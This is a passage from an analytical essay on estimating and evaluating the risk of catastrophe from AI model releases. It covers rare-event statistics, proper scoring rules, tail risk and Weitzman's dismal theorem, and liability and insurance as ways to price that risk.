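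Ten clean years wouldn't confirm the forecast of 0.1 percent either. A risk of 0.5 percent would produce the same clean record 22 percent of the time, and ruling out every risk above 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 clean releases, or a century at this rate. These figures assume that the releases are independent. If the 300 models came in 30 families of ten, and each family shared a single 1 percent risk, the chance of a clean record would be 74 percent, compared with 5 percent if each model carried that risk independently.

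A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence about the risk per release than a year without one, but it would come only after the harm was done. A year without a catastrophe has a 97 percent chance if the risk per release is 0.1 percent and a 74 percent chance if it is 1 percent, so it raises the odds on the lower figure by a factor of only 1.3. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 3 percent at the lower risk and 26 percent at the higher. After such a year, an observer who had thought the two figures equally likely would put about 90 percent on the higher one.

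Medical researchers ask for far more data before they trust a risk model. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, tested six published models on samples of different sizes and recommended at least 100 events, ideally 200 or more. At one catastrophe per 1,000 releases, collecting 100 events would take more than 3,000 years. The medical standard is stricter because it covers a model's performance over its whole range of predictions, whereas the 300 releases would only rule out a tenfold error in the average. *External validation of clinical prediction models* explains that researchers often treat the number of events as the effective sample size, so thousands of cases without an event add little.

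A calibration check can mislead even when it includes dozens of events. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* simulates 100 checks of a model that predicts which covid patients will deteriorate, assuming the model's predictions are exactly right. Each check has 100 patients and about 43 events, yet the calibration curves scatter widely around the true one.

### Substitutes for a record of catastrophes

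One substitute is to count near misses, such as a plot that the police stop just before an attack. Suppose 10 percent of releases lead to a dangerous incident and one incident in 100 becomes a catastrophe, so the risk is 0.001 per release. Observers would see about three incidents a year, enough to tell within a few years whether the incident rate was 20 percent instead of 10. But if one incident in ten becomes a catastrophe, the risk is ten times higher, and there is still a 39 percent chance that nine incidents, about three years' worth, would include no catastrophe. The method assumes that someone knows what fraction of incidents become catastrophes and that this fraction stays the same, although a near miss often prompts people to improve their defences.

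In a computer, researchers can also measure the last step, because they can repeat each stage as often as they like, which they can't do with a foiled attack in the real world. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) does this by applying the splitting technique described earlier to a model's internal activations.

Another substitute is to extrapolate from smaller harms. Suppose AI causes 100 incidents a year with damage above $1 million, and each tenfold increase in damage makes incidents ten times rarer. Incidents above $1 trillion then have a frequency of 0.0001 a year. If each tenfold increase makes them only eight times rarer, that frequency is almost four times higher. But it would take several years to tell the two assumptions apart from incidents above $10 million, because they predict 10 and 12.5 of these a year. The extrapolation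 also assumes that the largest harms come about in the same way as the small ones, which is doubtful if most of the small ones are data leaks and the largest would be an epidemic. OpenAI's replays of real conversations have a similar limit, since they test forecasts of frequent misbehaviour but not the extrapolation to catastrophe.

Evaluators can also pool a group's forecasts of AI failures with its forecasts of other rare events. A group that gave a 0.1 percent probability to each of 1,000 unrelated events a year, such as the failure of a particular bank or dam, would have 300 results within four months. Pooling assumes that skill at forecasting events with a long record, such as dam failures, carries over to AI failures.

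### What a scoring rule measures

A check on calibration alone gives forecasters a reason to hedge. Over a short run, they can protect their record by giving every model the average risk, even if they know one model is more dangerous. A proper scoring rule removes this incentive, because forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the true probability. The Brier score is one such rule. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The log score, another proper rule, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Lower is better for both.

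Schervish's *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989) showed that, under mild conditions, a proper scoring rule for yes-or-no events is a weighted average of decision losses over all break-even probabilities. Levinstein's *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (2017) builds such a rule from ordinary choices like whether to carry an umbrella.

1. Take a decision with break-even probability c. Scale the losses so that a needless precaution costs c and an unprepared-for event costs 1 − c.
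2. Someone with forecast p takes the precaution if p is above c. If the event happens, they lose 1 − c in every decision where c is above p. If it doesn't, they lose c in every decision where c is below p.
3. Give each break-even probability a weight w(c), and add up the losses.

The score is then

∫ from p to 1 of (1 − c) w(c) dc if the event happens, and

∫ from 0 to p of c w(c) dc if it doesn't.

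Levinstein interprets the weight as combining how likely a person is to face a decision with how much is at stake in it. A constant weight of 2 gives the Brier score, with a penalty of (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. A weight of 1/(c(1 − c)) gives the log score. Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the conditions for the theorem and note that the log score's total weight is infinite.

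The Brier score weights all break-even probabilities equally, so only 0.1 percent of its weight lies below 0.001. The log score gives about the same weight to every tenfold range below 0.01, such as 0.001 to 0.01 and 0.0001 to 0.001.

Because an error matters only when the break-even probability lies between the forecast and the true risk, a forecast p below the true risk r has an expected excess score of

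∫ from p to r of (r − c) w(c) dc.

Forecasting 0.01 percent when the true risk is 1 percent worsens the expected Brier score by about 0.0001 and the expected log score by about 0.036. In the running example, the developer would release the model based on this forecast, at an expected loss of about $9 billion. The table compares this mistake with three others.

| True risk | Forecast | Excess Brier score | Excess log score | Expected loss in the running example |
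|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.036 | $9 billion |
| 51% | 50% | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0 |
| 0.2% | 0.05% | 0.000002 | 0.0013 | $1 billion |
| 0.01% | 1 in 10 billion | 0.00000001 | 0.0013 | 0 |

The Brier score penalizes mistaking 1 percent for 0.01 percent no more than mistaking 51 percent for 50 percent. The log score clearly distinguishes those two errors, but it gives the same penalty to the last two errors, even though one costs $1 billion and the other doesn't change a correct decision. Levinstein makes a similar point about house fires. A homeowner would pay much more to insure against a 1 percent risk than a 0.01 percent risk, but would treat risks of one in a million and one in 10 million alike.

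The choice of score also changes the rankings of real forecasters. Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, compared ten people who had answered the same 21 yes-or-no questions about world events. Their rankings by Brier score and by log score had a correlation of only 0.15, though ten forecasters are a small sample. One forecaster came third on the Brier score and last on the log score, because some of that person's most confident forecasts were wrong. The forecasters' average Brier scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.31. A difference of 0.0001, which corresponds to a $9 billion mistake in the running example, would be hard to detect among differences that large.

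Proper scores also need a long record before the more accurate forecaster is likely to come out ahead. If the true risk is 1 percent per release, one forecaster may correctly say 1 percent while another says 0.01 percent. After 30 releases, there is a 74 percent chance that no catastrophe has happened, in which case the forecaster who said 0.01 percent has the better score under any strictly proper rule. This outcome remains more likely than not through the first 68 releases, or more than two years. An honest forecast has the best expected score, but most of its advantage comes from the rare years in which a catastrophe happens.

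### A score with adjustable penalties

Researchers who test methods for estimating rare failures needn't wait for outcomes, because they can choose failures whose true probability they already know. For this purpose, Parulekar and Liu devised the Shifted-Power Bregman loss. With true probability q and estimate p, the loss is

∫ from q to p of (t − q) × (t + ε)^(−α) dt.

This has the same form as the excess score above, with (t + ε)^(−α) as the weight on break-even probability t. α controls how steeply the weight rises as t approaches zero, and so how much worse it is to underestimate a probability than to overestimate it. The figures below use the formula with ε = 0 and estimates that are too low or too high by a factor of ten.

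| α | Familiar equivalent | Penalty for underestimating, divided by penalty for overestimating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Brier score | 0.01 |
| 1 | Log score, for small probabilities | 0.2 |
| 1.5 | None | 1 |
| 2 | Itakura–Saito loss, from earlier work on rare outputs | 4.8 |

Even the log score penalises a tenfold overestimate of a very small probability about five times as heavily as a tenfold underestimate, so an evaluator who chose it to encourage caution about rare disasters would discourage caution instead.

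Without the small constant ε, the loss for an estimate of exactly zero would be infinite whenever α is 1 or more. Sampling methods often produce such estimates when they never encounter the failure. If α is 2 and ε is a hundredth of the true probability, an estimate of zero has a loss of about 95, compared with about 6 for an estimate ten times too low. A smaller ε increases the loss for a zero estimate, so the evaluator still has to decide how heavily to penalize one. In Parulekar and Liu's experiments, though, the ranking of methods stayed the same when they varied ε over four orders of magnitude. They also rescale each loss so that a tenfold error counts about equally for a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 and one of 1 in a billion, and an optional setting gives rarer failures extra weight.

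One study compared four estimators on three small language models with one, two and four layers. As in Wu and Hilton's work, the task was to estimate how often a particular token would be the model's top choice. The tokens tested had probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. With α at 1.5, the study's own splitting method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with an older method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, on the two-layer model. With α at 2, Quadratic Logit Decomposition did best. It recombines parts of the model's activations as if they were independent, which tends to make its estimates too high, especially for the rarest tokens.

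A consistently biased estimator can score better than one that errs in both directions. Suppose one estimator is five times too high half the time and five times too low the other half, while another is always ten times too high. With α at 1.5, their average losses are 1.37 and 2.96, so the first is better. With α at 2, the losses are 1.60 and 1.40, and the second is better because it never underestimates, which is the mistake penalized more heavily. This can happen even with a proper score, which guarantees only that the exact truth does best. An evaluator who knew that an estimator was always ten times too high could divide its estimates by ten to make them exact.

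Parulekar and Liu acknowledge that they have tested only tiny models on random sequences of tokens. Their reference probabilities are also uncertain. An event with a probability of 1 in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion samples, which gives a standard error of roughly 48 percent. Catastrophes have no reference probability, so the loss can help a developer choose an estimation method, but the developer can't use it to check the method's estimate of catastrophic risk.

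### Rare-event-stable metrics

Nikolopoulos (2025), in *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, approaches rarity differently. He evaluates alarms, which turn a forecast into a yes or no at some cut-off. Common measures of alarm quality, such as the F1 score, push the best cut-off towards 1 as events become rarer. In one set of his simulations, the F1 cut-off rose from about 0.55 to 0.99 as the event's frequency fell from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million. His main alternative is

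H / (a × F + 1 − a),

where H is the share of events the alarm catches, F is the share of non-events that set it off, and a, between 0 and 1, expresses how much the user minds false alarms. The event's frequency doesn't appear in the formula. He calls such measures rare-event-stable because their best cut-offs stay away from 0 and 1, and in the same simulations the cut-off averaged 0.39 with a at 0.5.

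For release decisions, this stability is a defect. Consider an alarm that catches 90 percent of the models that would cause a catastrophe and goes off for 10 percent of harmless ones. With a at 0.5, the metric gives it a value of 1.64 however rare catastrophic models are, compared with 0 for never raising an alarm. If one model in 100 would cause a catastrophe, then over a million releases the alarm prevents 9,000 catastrophes, saving $9,000 trillion, and sacrifices $99 trillion in benefits, so it is well worth using. If one model in a million would, the alarm saves $0.9 trillion and sacrifices $100 trillion, so it is better not to use it.

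Nikolopoulos anticipates this objection and argues that in many high-stakes settings, the harm from missing an event is roughly inversely proportional to the event's frequency. Larger disasters do tend to be rarer. But if better safeguards make a particular kind of epidemic ten times less likely, an epidemic that still occurs doesn't kill ten times as many people.

Nikolopoulos's simulations also hold the forecasts fixed while the event becomes 10,000 times rarer, so the forecasts can't stay calibrated. A forecaster who recalibrated them wouldn't need a new metric to get a stable cut-off, because the break-even probability B / (B + L) doesn't depend on how common the event is. The metric also needs observed events. At a frequency of 1 in a million, each simulated sample had 20 events among 20 million non-events, whereas H is undefined until the first catastrophe. Nikolopoulos is right that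 measures like the F1 score contain hidden trade-offs that shift with rarity, but a developer can avoid these by stating B and L directly.

### Judging forecasters after a disaster

After a catastrophe, people will ask who predicted it. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows why this is a bad way to judge forecasters. If evaluators look only at the cases where disaster struck, the best strategy is to always predict disaster, and honest forecasters look bad for having given the event its true, low probability.

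Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 observations and compared a forecaster who had all the available information with an "extremist" who added a large constant to the same forecasts. The extremist's mean squared error was about ten times higher, 6.96 against 0.67, but it was lower on the largest 5 percent of observations, 1.61 against 2.12. When the outcome was easy to predict, the well-informed forecaster did better even on the extreme cases, so scoring only those cases is most misleading for events that are hard to foresee.

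After the L'Aquila earthquake killed 309 people in 2009, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter for failing to warn the public. The country's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015. Someone forecasting AI failures who expected similar treatment would have reason to exaggerate every risk. Until the first one occurs, forecasters are instead tempted to understate the risk, because low forecasts look better with each year that passes without a catastrophe. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) warns that sorting forecasts by outcome is enough to bias their evaluation.

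Evaluators can instead group cases by the forecast, as a calibration check does, or give extra weight to the thresholds at which people would act. When Lerch and colleagues scored the simulated forecasts with proper scores weighted towards high thresholds, the well-informed forecaster came first again. But in several of their tests, the ordinary log score distinguished correct from incorrect forecasts at least as well as the weighted scores did.

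In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in current weather research. They compared three AI models with a physics-based model on record-breaking heat, cold and wind in 2022. The physics-based model tended to do best when they scored only the records that occurred, while the AI models generally did better on weighted scores that also counted false alarms. The AI models predicted too few records and the physics-based model raised more false alarms, so the ranking depended on how each measure treated misses and false alarms. One of the weighted scores penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. That ratio follows from the formula, and a user who weighs the two errors differently would have no reason to adopt it.

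### Whether costs can stay out of the evaluation

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters can still ignore the losses from wrong decisions, because their best policy is to report what they believe. An evaluator ranking imperfect forecasters can't ignore those losses, because every proper score gives weights to break-even probabilities, and the ranking can depend on the weights. The exception is when one forecaster's decisions lead to smaller losses than a rival's at every break-even probability. By Schervish's theorem, that forecaster then has the better score whatever the weights.

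Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, show that switching to a calibration measure doesn't avoid the problem. Expected calibration error doesn't correspond to any set of weights on yes-or-no decisions, because the effect of changing one forecast depends on the other forecasts in its group, while the loss from one decision doesn't depend on the others. Calibration Decision Loss is tied to decisions, but it measures the loss to whichever user loses most, and that user's break-even probability may be far from the developer's.

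The evaluator also has to know how people will use the forecasts. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues give an example with two models. One had higher losses than the other under both a fixed and a cost-based cut-off, but a lower loss when users relied only on its ranking of cases (0.188 against 0.248). A developer that used forecasts only to pick out its riskiest AI models might therefore choose a different forecaster than a developer that compared each forecast with a break-even probability.

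Schneider and colleagues propose that evaluators choose a realistic distribution of costs and average the decision losses over it. They call the log score's weights pathological because much of the weight falls on decisions in which one kind of error costs almost nothing and a trivial policy is enough. This criticism is too strong for catastrophic risk. Withholding a model costs little compared with a catastrophe, but that is still $1 billion in the running example, and the right choice depends on small probabilities. The log score's real weakness here is that its weight extends to zero, far below any break-even probability the developer might have.

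Putting all the weight on a single break-even probability would go too far in the other direction. Merkle and Steyvers point out that a score with narrowly concentrated weights gives practically the same result to a forecaster who always says 50 percent and one who always says 85 percent. Spreading the weight over a range is more useful when people disagree about the costs. If a release is worth $1 billion and estimates of the loss in a catastrophe run from $200 billion to $5 trillion, the break-even probability is between about 0.02 percent and 0.5 percent. A forecast of 0.01 percent for a true risk of 1 percent leads to the wrong decision everywhere in this range, at an expected cost of between $1 billion and $49 billion, so people at both ends can agree that the forecast was bad. A forecast of 0.05 percent for a true risk of 0.2 percent changes the decision only for people whose break-even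 probability is between those two figures, and the evaluator can't say how much the error matters without deciding how much weight to give them.

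## When the cost of a catastrophe is unknown

Nobody knows what an AI catastrophe would cost. The running example assumes a loss of $1 trillion, but *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) puts the direct health-related losses from COVID-19 at more than $10 trillion for the United States alone. If an epidemic enabled by a model cost $10 trillion, the break-even probability for a release worth $1 billion would fall from about 0.001 to 0.0001. A developer whose model had a 0.0005 probability of causing a catastrophe should release it if the loss would be $1 trillion and withhold it if the loss would be $10 trillion, so a better estimate of the probability wouldn't help it choose.

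### When the average loss is enough

The best defence of the standard method is that a developer needs only the average loss. Release has an expected value of (1 − p) × B − p × L, and this formula counts every dollar of loss equally. Suppose a catastrophe is equally likely to cost $100 billion or $1.9 trillion. For any fixed p, the release has the same expected value as if the catastrophe were known to cost $1 trillion, so the break-even probability is still about 0.001. If experts disagree about the cost, the developer can average their estimates, giving more weight to the experts it trusts more. *Aligning Training Loss to Evaluation Metrics in Deep Learning* (Komisarenko, 2026) does something similar for classifiers whose users can't say exactly what a mistake costs. It models the cost as a probability distribution, which can be based on experts' opinions.

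However, the developer has to average the losses, not the break-even probabilities. The two losses above have break-even probabilities of about 0.0099 and 0.0005, which average 0.0052. A developer that used this average would release a model with a 0.002 probability of catastrophe, at an expected loss of about $1 billion. Using the median loss can be just as misleading. If nine experts estimate the loss at $100 billion and one estimates it at $10 trillion, the median is $100 billion but the average is $1.09 trillion.

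### When probability and loss rise together

A developer is usually unsure about p as well as L, and both may depend on how much the model helps attackers. More help makes an attack more likely to succeed and probably makes a successful attack worse. Suppose a developer considers two cases equally likely.

| Case | Probability of catastrophe | Loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is of little use to attackers | 0.0001 | $100 billion | $0.01 billion |
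| The model is very useful to attackers | 0.002 | $2 trillion | $4 billion |
| Average of the two | 0.00105 | $1.05 trillion | $2.0 billion |

Multiplying the average probability by the average loss gives an expected loss of $1.1 billion, but the correct figure is $2.0 billion. A release worth $1.5 billion would therefore seem justified under the incorrect figure, even though its expected loss exceeds its value.

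The developer can correct the error by using the average loss given that a catastrophe occurs. A catastrophe is 20 times as likely in the second case as in the first, so if one occurs, there is a 95 percent chance that the model was very useful to attackers. That average loss is therefore $1.91 trillion, and multiplying it by 0.00105 gives the correct $2.0 billion.

One group can still estimate p while another estimates the costs, but the second group has to be asked how bad a catastrophe would be if this model did cause one. The simulation that Murray and colleagues use multiplies probability and damage within each run and then averages the results, which gives the right answer only if the draws reflect the link between probability and damage.

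Every year the US Treasury describes an imaginary terrorist attack in detail and asks insurers what it would cost. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes that the government run the same exercise for AI. The terrorism programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year, and all but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while a cyberattack disables a large cloud provider. Losses in another modelled attack, on nuclear power plants, exceeded $240 billion.

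Each exercise prices a single scenario, and a release decision needs an average over many, weighted by their probabilities. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, describe a procedure that would supply one. A team writes detailed scenarios, underwriters working independently give each a probability and a loss, and both groups repeat the process. Suppose they produce three scenarios for a release:

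- a 0.0003 probability of losing $200 billion
- a 0.0001 probability of losing $2 trillion
- a 0.00002 probability of losing $10 trillion

The expected loss is $0.46 billion, and the average loss given a catastrophe is about $1.1 trillion. But an overlooked fourth scenario, with a 0.00001 probability of losing $50 trillion, would add $0.5 billion to the expected loss. *Dark Speculation* treats such omissions as the central difficulty, since analysts of AI risk can't list everything that might go wrong. Repeating the exercise should reduce the number of omissions, though nobody could know when none were left.

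Insurers' cost estimates will also be too low for a release decision if they cover only insured damage. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that the September 11 attacks cost about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, including $56 billion from deaths and destroyed property. Much of the rest came from frightened consumers changing their behaviour. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI catastrophe with $100 billion in direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it set off an economic slowdown and insurers withdrew cover.

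### Averages that depend on the largest losses

Even the right kind of average is hard to estimate if most of it comes from losses larger than any on record. Analysts often describe large losses with a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds x is (m / x)^α, where m is the smallest loss that counts as a catastrophe and α is the tail exponent. Very large losses are more common when the exponent is lower.

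When the exponent α is above 1, the average loss is α / (α − 1) times the minimum. That is 3 times at an exponent of 1.5, 11 times at 1.1 and 101 times at 1.01. At 1 or below, the average is infinite. The table uses a minimum of $100 billion and shows the effect of capping the loss, so that anything larger counts as the cap. The lower cap is roughly a year of world output.

| Tail exponent | Average loss, no cap | Capped at $100 trillion | Capped at $10,000 trillion |
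|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $300 billion | $294 billion | $299 billion |
| 1.1 | $1.1 trillion | $0.6 trillion | $0.8 trillion |
| 1.01 | $10.1 trillion | $0.8 trillion | $1.2 trillion |
| 0.5 | Infinite | $6.2 trillion | $63 trillion |

A release worth $1 billion with a 0.0005 probability of catastrophe is worthwhile if the average loss from a catastrophe is below about $2 trillion. Without a cap on losses, the developer should release the model at an exponent of 1.1 and withhold it at 1.01. Yet these two distributions look almost the same. The share of catastrophes that cost more than $1 trillion is 7.9 percent at 1.1 and 9.8 percent at 1.01. Telling the distributions apart with reasonable confidence would take more than 500 recorded catastrophes. At 1.1, half of the uncapped average comes from the one catastrophe in 2,000 that costs more than $100 trillion.

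Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, suggests checking whether a decision stops changing as the analyst considers more extreme events. His example is a rule for how far to build from an earthquake fault. Planners who prepare for the worst earthquake in 100 years might require 100 metres. They then repeat the analysis for rarer and larger earthquakes. If the distance barely changes, they can stop. If it grows to 200, 400 and 1,000 metres without levelling off, there is no best distance. In the table, the average levels off when the exponent is 1.5, but when it is 0.5, raising the cap a hundredfold makes the average ten times larger.

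### The dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Weitzman argued that this kind of trouble is hard to avoid. A dollar matters more to someone who has little, so a society that has lost nearly everything would value an extra dollar far more than a rich one. The coefficient of relative risk aversion describes how fast this value rises as consumption falls. If the coefficient is 2, which Weitzman considered plausible, halving consumption makes an extra dollar four times as valuable, and cutting consumption to a hundredth makes it 10,000 times as valuable.

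The argument starts from uncertainty about the growth of consumption.

1. Suppose growth follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and analysts know its spread. Disastrous falls are then so improbable that the average value of an extra future dollar is finite.
2. In practice analysts have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations, and it might be larger than they think.
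3. Averaging over the possible spreads turns the bell curve into a Student-t distribution. It looks similar in the middle, but its extremes are much more probable.
4. As the fall gets deeper, its probability now shrinks more slowly than the value of an extra dollar grows. The average is infinite, however many observations the analysts have.

Weitzman knew that an infinite answer was useless, so he set a floor under consumption. The height of the floor depends on how much society would pay to reduce the risk of its own destruction. He expressed this as a number that can be read as the value of civilisation in multiples of annual consumption. Under the dismal theorem, the average value of an extra future dollar grows without limit as this number rises, and more data can't prevent this.

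The effect is large even at finite values. With a risk aversion of 2 and a value of 1,000, the formula implies that society should give up 83 percent of its consumption to avoid a 0.5 percent chance of catastrophe. With a value of 100, it should give up 33 percent. Weitzman thought nobody could estimate this value to better than a factor of ten.

He listed "runaway computer systems" among a few other dangers to which the theorem might apply, though he thought climate change was more pressing. He worried less about asteroids because scientists know roughly how often large ones strike, and less about genetically modified crops because evolution has already tried countless mutations without disaster. AI has no comparable record or reason to expect the damage to be limited, so by these criteria it is closer to climate change.

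Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, and developed the point in his 2010 paper. One condition is that the value of an extra dollar grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society that believed this would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid, however small the chance of a collision. Real societies tolerate very small risks of disaster when prevention is extremely expensive. *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* makes a similar objection and adds that, once the value of an extra dollar has a limit, a thinner-tailed distribution can justify more spending on prevention than a fatter-tailed one.

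Nordhaus also looked for sufficiently heavy tails in economic history, using data on 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. He estimated a tail exponent of 4.2 for large falls in output per person, and 2.4 for falls of more than 70 percent. He put the danger point at a risk aversion one above the exponent, but that formula doesn't match his estimates. He measured how the chance of exceeding a given fall declines, and for an exponent measured that way the danger point is the exponent itself. A risk aversion of 2 is still below both estimates, but it is within one standard error (0.75) of the lower one. A ruined country can also get food and loans from its neighbours, which the world as a whole could not.

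His most useful point for a release decision is that the theorem does not include policies. If the worst outcomes would occur whatever people did, they don't affect the comparison between options, however terrible they are. A developer therefore has to ask how much its own release adds to the extreme risks.

In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman replied that his conclusions did not depend on one mathematical form. Nordhaus's own climate models used the utility function he was criticising, so if its extreme results were a reason to reject it, the results of those models were in doubt too. Putting a limit on temperature wouldn't settle the matter either, because the damage at that limit would still be unknown.

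Nordhaus is right that nobody should act as if the loss were infinite, and the theorem can't show that every release is too dangerous. Weitzman himself asked whether such a principle would "freeze all progress if taken too literally". But once the loss is treated as finite, its size depends heavily on the value the developer puts on civilisation.

### Pricing deaths and extinction

Economists usually price deaths by asking what people would pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $500 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, they would pay $5 million in total to prevent one expected death, an amount called the value of a statistical life. Weitzman's rough estimate of this value is 100 times a person's annual consumption, or about $1 million at a world average of $10,000 a year. At that value, a catastrophe that killed 800 million people, the size used in the expert surveys,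 would cost $800 trillion. A release worth $1 billion would then break even if it had a 1 in 800,000 chance of causing the catastrophe. If everyone died, the loss would be $8,000 trillion and the break-even probability would be 1 in 8 million.

The figure for extinction is a large extrapolation, because people who pay to reduce a small personal risk expect their families and their society to outlive them. Weitzman assumed that the value of civilisation is much higher than the usual value of a life would suggest. If it were ten times higher, the break-even probability would be 1 in 80 million, and counting the people who would never be born could lower it much further. Nordhaus would still insist on a finite value, since an infinite one would forbid any release that carried any risk of extinction.

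Others might assign an enormous value to the benefits of release. Dan Hendrycks warns in *Suicidal Compassion* that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to achieve it. Someone who counted that future as a benefit could accept a risk that others would find monstrous. The formula's result depends on the values the analyst enters, so it can't settle this disagreement.

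The dollar value placed on a life matters less when the benefits of a release are also lives. Suppose a harmless release would save 1,000 people through better medicine and a catastrophe would kill a million. An analyst should use the same value for lives saved and lives lost, so the release breaks even at a catastrophe probability of 1 in 1,001 whether a life is valued at $1 million or $10 million. The dollar value matters most when the benefit is mainly money or convenience.

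### Private and social costs

Bankruptcy can raise a developer's break-even probability far above society's, as in the earlier example of a developer with $50 billion to lose. Its share of the benefit and its chance of being held liable matter too. A developer that receives a benefit b, can pay at most A, and would be held liable with probability h has a break-even probability of

b / (b + h × min(L, A)),

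where min(L, A) is the smaller of the loss and what the developer can pay. The table uses a social benefit of $1 billion and a loss of $1 trillion, for which society's break-even probability is about 0.1 percent. It leaves out other private losses, such as the profits from future releases.

| Developer's share of the benefit | Chance of being held liable | Most it can pay | Developer's break-even probability |
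|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | $20 billion | 4.8% |
| All | 100% | $500 billion | 0.2% |
| All | 10% | $500 billion | 2% |
| One fifth | 100% | $1 trillion | 0.02% |

In the last row, the developer is too cautious because it would pay for the whole loss while customers receive most of the benefit. Stricter liability therefore improves decisions only up to a point. For catastrophes, however, most developers are likely to be in one of the situations shown in the first three rows.

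Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked which companies could survive a $20 billion liability. He concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay, OpenAI and Anthropic might manage by raising more money, and most of the smaller start-ups would probably go bankrupt. His figures date from 2025, when he put Anthropic's value at about $60 billion, and are already out of date. But a higher market value protects victims less than it seems to, because it mostly reflects investors' hope of future profits. Much of that value would vanish after a catastrophe, when victims needed to be paid.

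### Liability, insurance and government premiums

Charging developers before a catastrophe happens can make them take more of the loss into account. Suppose a release has a 0.0015 probability of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. Society would lose about $500 million net in expectation, but a developer with $50 billion in assets expects to pay only $75 million and gain $1 billion. If the developer had to buy insurance for the full $1 trillion at a fair price, the premium would be $1.5 billion and it would withhold the model.

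No private insurer could sell such a policy. Trout puts the limit of commercial cover at about $20 billion, for which a fair premium would be only $30 million, too little to change the decision. But Trout's case for insurance rests more on how insurers prevent losses, such as by setting safety standards and monitoring their customers. If an insurer's conditions cut the probability from 0.0015 to 0.0005, the release would become worthwhile. However, insured companies have less reason to be careful, and Trout accepts that insurers sometimes fail to correct for this. He favours compulsory insurance for catastrophic risks only, preferably from a specialised insurer or a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers). Trout works for a company that insures AI, which has an interest in such a rule.

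Trout suggests that the government charge developers risk-based premiums for disasters too large for the market to insure. The government would probably have to help after such a disaster anyway, so developers now get part of that protection free. He likens the premiums to a Pigouvian tax, which charges people for the harm their activity does to others. The government would still need estimates of p and L. If it set L ten times too low, the premium in the example would be $150 million and the developer would release the model.

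Trout and colleagues also discuss changes to liability law, including legal scholar Gabriel Weil's idea of punitive damages for near misses. If, as in the earlier figures, 10 percent of releases lead to an incident and one incident in 100 becomes a catastrophe, charging a developer $10 billion per incident would cost it an average of $1 billion per release, the same as charging $1 trillion per catastrophe. Many developers could pay $10 billion, but few if any could pay $1 trillion. However, a court would have to know how often such incidents turn into catastrophes, and developers would have a strong reason to hide incidents.

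Catastrophe bonds would bring in investors from outside the insurance industry. Investors put up money in advance and earn high interest, but lose the money if a specified disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes that each developer pay a base rate plus a surcharge that depends on its safety practices. Some economists hope the price of such bonds would reflect what investors know about the risk. Trout and colleagues doubt the bonds could replace detailed assessment, because developers know far more about their models than investors do. Catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5 percent of cyber insurance cover.

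Insurers have trouble pricing even the smaller losses. EconoFact, an economics website, cites a 2025 report that OpenAI had been unable to buy as much cover as it might need for lawsuits. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends a federal database of AI incidents, modelled on the one for aviation, to supply the data insurers lack. That would help with common losses but less with catastrophes, because even hundreds of large losses might not be enough to estimate the tail exponent.

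### Delay and rivals

The cost of withholding a model is also uncertain, because the benefit B depends on how long the delay lasts and what happens in the meantime. If a release brings $1 billion spread evenly over a year, a one-month delay costs about $83 million. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the delay is worthwhile when it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than about 0.00008.

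Delay can also leave other dangers in place. In April 2026, Anthropic initially withheld its Mythos model from the public because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws, but it gave critical infrastructure providers early access. Trout and colleagues report that Mozilla used Mythos to ship 423 security fixes for its Firefox browser that month, compared with 258 in all of 2025. The benefit of such a model includes preventing attacks through these fixes, and the average benefit may depend on rare large disasters, just as the average loss does.

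A rival that will release a similar model anyway reduces both B and L. Suppose the rival's model already carries a 0.0005 probability of catastrophe and a second model would raise this to 0.0006. Customers would get most of the benefit from the rival, so the second release adds only $100 million in value through lower prices and more choice. It also adds $100 million in expected losses, so it breaks even. A developer that subtracted the rival's share from the risk but not from the benefit would wrongly expect society to gain $900 million.

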